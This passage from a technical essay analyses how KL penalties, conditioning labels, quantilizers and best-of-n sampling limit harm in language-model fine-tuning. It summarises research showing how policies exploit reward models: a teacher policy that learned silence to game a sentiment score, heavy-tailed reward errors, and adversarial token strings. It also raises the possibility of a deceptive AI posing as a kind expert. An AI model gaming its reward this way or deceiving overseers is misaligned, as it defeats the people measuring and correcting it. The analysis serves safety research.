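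A long prompt adds more computation than a tag, which is only one token. The HHH prompt has 4,600 words, or perhaps 6,000 tokens, so with a 200-token reply the reference model would process about thirty times as many tokens as it would without the prompt. Because the reference model never changes, a program can process the prompt once and reuse the result, but the stored result takes up memory and the model must still attend to it for each new token.

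If developers use the tag in the policy but forget it in the reference model, the policy starts out with low harm. The penalty then pulls it towards the unconditioned base, and the optimum is the same as if nobody had used a tag. Leaving the tag out of only the policy doesn't change the optimum, but it gives training a worse starting point, which context distillation beforehand could fix.

A quantilizer draws its n replies from the model conditioned on c, so every draw requires compute to process the prompt. No reply becomes more than n times as likely as under the conditioned model, or more than n/P(G) times as likely as under the original model. With 1,000 draws, the limit relative to the original model is about 1,060 for the toxicity label from the earlier examples and a million for the expert label, which one output in a thousand passes.

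### How much reward cancels a label

Take the toxicity label again, with base harm at 1% and a label that passes 10% of harmful outputs and 95% of benign ones. Conditioning moves the odds of harm from 1:99 to about 1:940. Now suppose the reward model makes a mistake and gives every harmful output one unit more than every benign one. The optimal policy's odds of harm are

(1/99) × (0.10/0.95) × exp(1/β).

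| Strength of the penalty | Harm without the label | Harm with the label | Odds with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1% | 0.11% | 1:940 |
| β = 1 | 2.7% | 0.29% | 1:346 |
| β = 0.25 | 36% | 5.5% | 1:17 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 96% | 23:1 |

The label divides the odds of a harmful output by 9.5. An extra reward of β·log 9.5, or about 2.25β, for harmful outputs multiplies those odds by 9.5 and cancels the label's effect. For this to happen, the reward model has to overrate harmful outputs by about 2.25 units at β = 1, but only by about 0.23 units at β = 0.1.

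Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. If the scorer always prefers a harmful reply, the reply chosen from 100 draws is harmful 63% of the time with the original base and 10% of the time with the conditioned one. With 1,000 draws, the figures are over 99.9% and 65%. The label lets developers draw about nine times as many samples for the same risk, but the risk still rises with the number of draws.

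An output that the label excludes completely keeps zero probability for every β, because exp(r/β) times zero is zero. This advantage of hard labels covers only the outputs they exclude. If a hard label misses a tenth of the harmful outputs and they all earn the extra unit of reward, the odds at β = 0.1 are again 23:1. The protection is better only if the label excludes the harmful outputs that the reward overrates most.

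None of the three bases rules out any reply by itself, because a language model's last step gives every token some probability. To rule replies out completely, developers have to block certain tokens or discard replies that fail a check, which they can do with any base. They can also subtract a fixed amount from the reward when a classifier flags a reply. Subtracting one unit would cancel the harmful reply's advantage at any β, whereas the evidence in a conditioned reference counts for less as β shrinks.

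The arithmetic doesn't depend on how the base got its harm rate. Given the same reward mistake, a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint with 0.106% harm would also reach 96%. To keep harm at 1% with β = 0.1, the base would have to write a harmful reply no more than about once in 2.2 million attempts. No experiment so far has come close to measuring a rate that low.

### Drawing more samples from a prompted model

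In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues that quantilizing mostly doesn't make a prompted model more useful for a given amount of danger. His base distribution is what a good person would do when attempting the task. A developer approximates it by prompting the model with the start of such a person's plan. A single sample is then about as safe and as capable as a random good person, so it almost certainly won't take over the world or solve quantum chemistry. Even a single sample can be unsafe, though, because a bad person who believes he is good would fit the prompt equally well.

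A developer can ask for an extremely capable person instead, or draw many samples and keep the best. Jermyn argues that both approaches move outputs outside the range that made the base distribution trustworthy. With enough samples, the model may imitate a biologist better than any who is likely to exist, or an extremely capable but realistic one on her best day. It may also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and kind biologist. The first two could still do damage by accident, for example by inventing something that makes engineered pandemics easier, and Jermyn doesn't know how to avoid the third.

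He also thinks the method is inefficient. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives about ten bits of optimization (log₂ 1,000) but takes 1,000 times the compute of drawing one sample. Developers might get more by training a larger model for longer.

One commenter on the post objects that quantilizers were never meant to improve on a generative model, only to be safer than an ordinary maximizer when the training distribution is already safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter suggests getting around the tradeoff between power and safety by training a second model on the selected samples, but expects the tradeoff to matter less than an unsafe training distribution. That expectation seems right to me for language models, because harm that is already common in the base distribution doesn't require an unusual author.

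Another commenter says that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that any useful limit exists. Strictly, Taylor's bound requires only that the expected harm under the base distribution be finite. But if the base distribution gives even a tiny probability to an enormous catastrophe, the expected harm may be finite and still too large for the bound to be reassuring.

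A third approach in the replies resembles feedback tagging. If the training data includes rewards, a developer can build a quantilizer by conditioning on a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. Its proponent would then add the model's outputs to the training data, so that the standard for "pretty good" rises gradually and nobody has to ask for a superhuman author. Jermyn concedes that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating an AI, but this doesn't reassure him much, because there could be a continuous path from an average person to a dangerous model.

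In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey makes the harsher objection that a prompted language model is already a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. Any long prompt is extremely improbable, so the guarantee is very weak even before anyone draws a second sample. Like the 1/P(G) cap, this objection is too pessimistic if the prompt works only by identifying a common kind of author.

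Jermyn's worry about strange authors applies most directly to the prompted raw model, which learned to imitate everyone. Conditioning on a good tag removes an author only if the scorer gives that author's text low scores, and a deceptive author would presumably write text that scores well. Fine-tuning probably makes strange authors rarer, since the model puts most of its probability on one assistant's voice. But if a checkpoint has also become less likely to produce unusual good answers, the optimizer needs more draws to find them, and each extra draw is another chance to get something strange.

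### Why a learned imitator can be a poor reference

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit to a model trained to imitate people can fail even when the imitation is excellent. If those people would never do a certain terrible thing, a KL limit to their actual behaviour would rule it out, because the divergence would be infinite. But developers have only the imitator to use as the base distribution.

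The simplest result is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Training makes the divergence from the people to the imitator small, and reinforcement learning keeps the divergence from the policy to the imitator small, but the divergence from the policy to the people can still be infinite. For example, suppose people never press a button and the imitator presses it once in a million attempts. If the policy is identical to the imitator, the first two divergences are small, but the policy still sometimes presses the button.

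The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its program is. Let U be any utility function, E any event that hasn't happened yet, and v any value below the best achievable. Once E happens, there is a policy that scores above v and has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

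Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant.

The proof builds a double for each hypothesis. For the hypothesis that people always behave well, the double predicts that they behave well until an event E and then do whatever gets the most reward. E might be something simple, such as the calendar reaching a certain year. The double's program is only Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't distinguish them. After E, a policy can follow the double while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at or below Δ bits. If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and a policy that always switched would have a KL divergence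 of about 21 nats.

More training data helps very little. It rules out the simplest events by making them familiar, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem also does not depend on unbounded reward, because it assumes utilities between 0 and 1.

Cohen and colleagues then tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a raw pretrained model, to write both sides of a teacher-student conversation. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning to elicit student replies that a small sentiment model scored as positive. They built a strict limit into the policy that capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty with a fixed β.

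With 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence led the student to stay silent too. The policy used much of its KL allowance on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL divergence. The policy also changed from double to single spacing, which fit more replies in. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 85%.

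If a policy always produces one behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the base model, the base model must produce that behaviour at least once in about 22,000 attempts. The researchers find it implausible that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the model gave silence more probability than people do. They also found that longer conversations with the same total divergence limit had at least as large a share of empty replies. Divergence per token falls in these longer conversations, so developers who watch only that measure might think the policy was behaving better.

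The experiment supports part of the theory. Silence was simple and the imitator gave it some probability, but the researchers didn't show that policies with nearly the highest reward are generally simple. They describe the result as bad rather than catastrophic and accept that present systems are too weak to show the full failure.

The reference in this experiment was itself a prompted raw model, since it was given the start of a transcript. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a fine-tuned or tagged reference. The theorem's logic applies to both, because any model trained on a finite set of examples must extrapolate in a new situation. However, the number of nats needed to produce a given behaviour can differ. Making a behaviour certain takes log(1/p) nats if the base gives it probability p, so demonstrations that made silence 1,000 times rarer would add 6.9 nats. The toxicity label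 would add about 2.3 nats for a harmful behaviour. Both increases are small for an optimizer with an allowance of 20 nats.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses put an action at 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the people it imitates would, so an optimizer that stays close to it also stays close to them. But nobody knows how to compute it for a language model, and the researchers are reluctant to substitute a handful of models when the stakes are catastrophic.

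*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) takes a similar but more practical approach. It assumes that some number of the models in a group are safe, without specifying which, compares the probabilities they give to the same output, and allows the sampler to abstain. A developer could try this with a group made up of a prompted model, a tagged model and a fine-tuned checkpoint. However, all three learned from much the same text, so they may be unsafe in the same ways.

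### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

The failure Cohen and colleagues describe comes from the imitator, while the one in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) comes from the reward. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The result depends on how often the error is extreme. The probability of extreme values falls very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly than any exponential curve in a heavy-tailed one.

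If rewards under the base are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero, by making very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising that to once in a thousand increases the average reward by about 1.5 and gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Raising the frequency of rewards above a million to once in a million outputs gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.000027 nats. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the outputs are no better than before. With heavy-tailed rewards, Z is also infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimal policy π* doesn't apply.

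Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for conditioning on high reward. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with the true value's, then the average true value of outputs with a reward above t falls back to the base's average as t rises. An extremely high score then nearly always results from an extreme error. This is relevant to quantilizers and to any feedback tag that marks only the highest scores. It wouldn't affect the 2023 toxicity tags, because their scores could only range from 0 to 1.

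Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues give a case where true value is normally distributed and the reward is wrong only on outputs of middling quality. The errors average zero and are light-tailed, but selecting for very high reward still brings the average true value back to zero, because the highest rewards go to mediocre outputs that the reward model overrates.

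The reward models measured so far look light-tailed. The researchers scored 16,000 replies from a chat version of Llama with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which makes it a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

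Whether the rewards are heavy-tailed depends on the base as well as the reward model, because the base determines which outputs are common enough to matter. Kwa and colleagues used replies from a fine-tuned chat model. They didn't test a raw pretrained model, which produces a wider range of odd text, some of which might get much stranger scores. Conditioning on a label that most outputs pass can't make the problem much worse, since it multiplies the probability of any extreme reward by at most 1/P(G), where P(G) is the probability that an output passes. It solves the problem only if it excludes the outputs with extreme errors. Limiting the reward above and below solves the problem for every base, but can introduce a new error when the true stakes are extreme, as in stock trading.

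### Stronger penalties and more cautious rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to Kwa and colleagues by changing the penalty. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π ‖ P) = log(E_π[(π(x)/P(x))^(α−1)]) / (α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities, and a quantilizer caps that ratio at 1/q. Orders in between penalize a large increase in a rare output's probability much more than KL does. In the example with rewards above 1,000, the divergence of order 2 is 6.9 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.013. With rewards above a million, the divergence of order 2 rises to 13.8 nats, while the KL divergence falls.

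They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter fine-tuned checkpoint. Because ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off. They found much the same contrast when they trained another model to exploit a reward model using meaningless strings of tokens, where the attack itself produced the heavy tails.

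These results are encouraging, but the "true" score came from another reward model, not from people. Part of the benefit may also come from holding the policy closer to its base, since a Rényi penalty of higher order is at least as strong as a KL penalty for the same β.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for rewards whose tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), the gain in measured reward from best-of-n sampling grows at most about as fast as (log n)^(1/θ). This bound limits the score but doesn't guarantee that the chosen reply is any better, so it is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' result about selecting for extreme scores.

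Developers can also try to correct the reward and rely less on the base. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give lower scores where it might be wrong. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the policy trained on the pessimistic model did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from its starting point. The comparison used win rates against other replies, so it doesn't establish that a pessimistic reward prevents rare harm.
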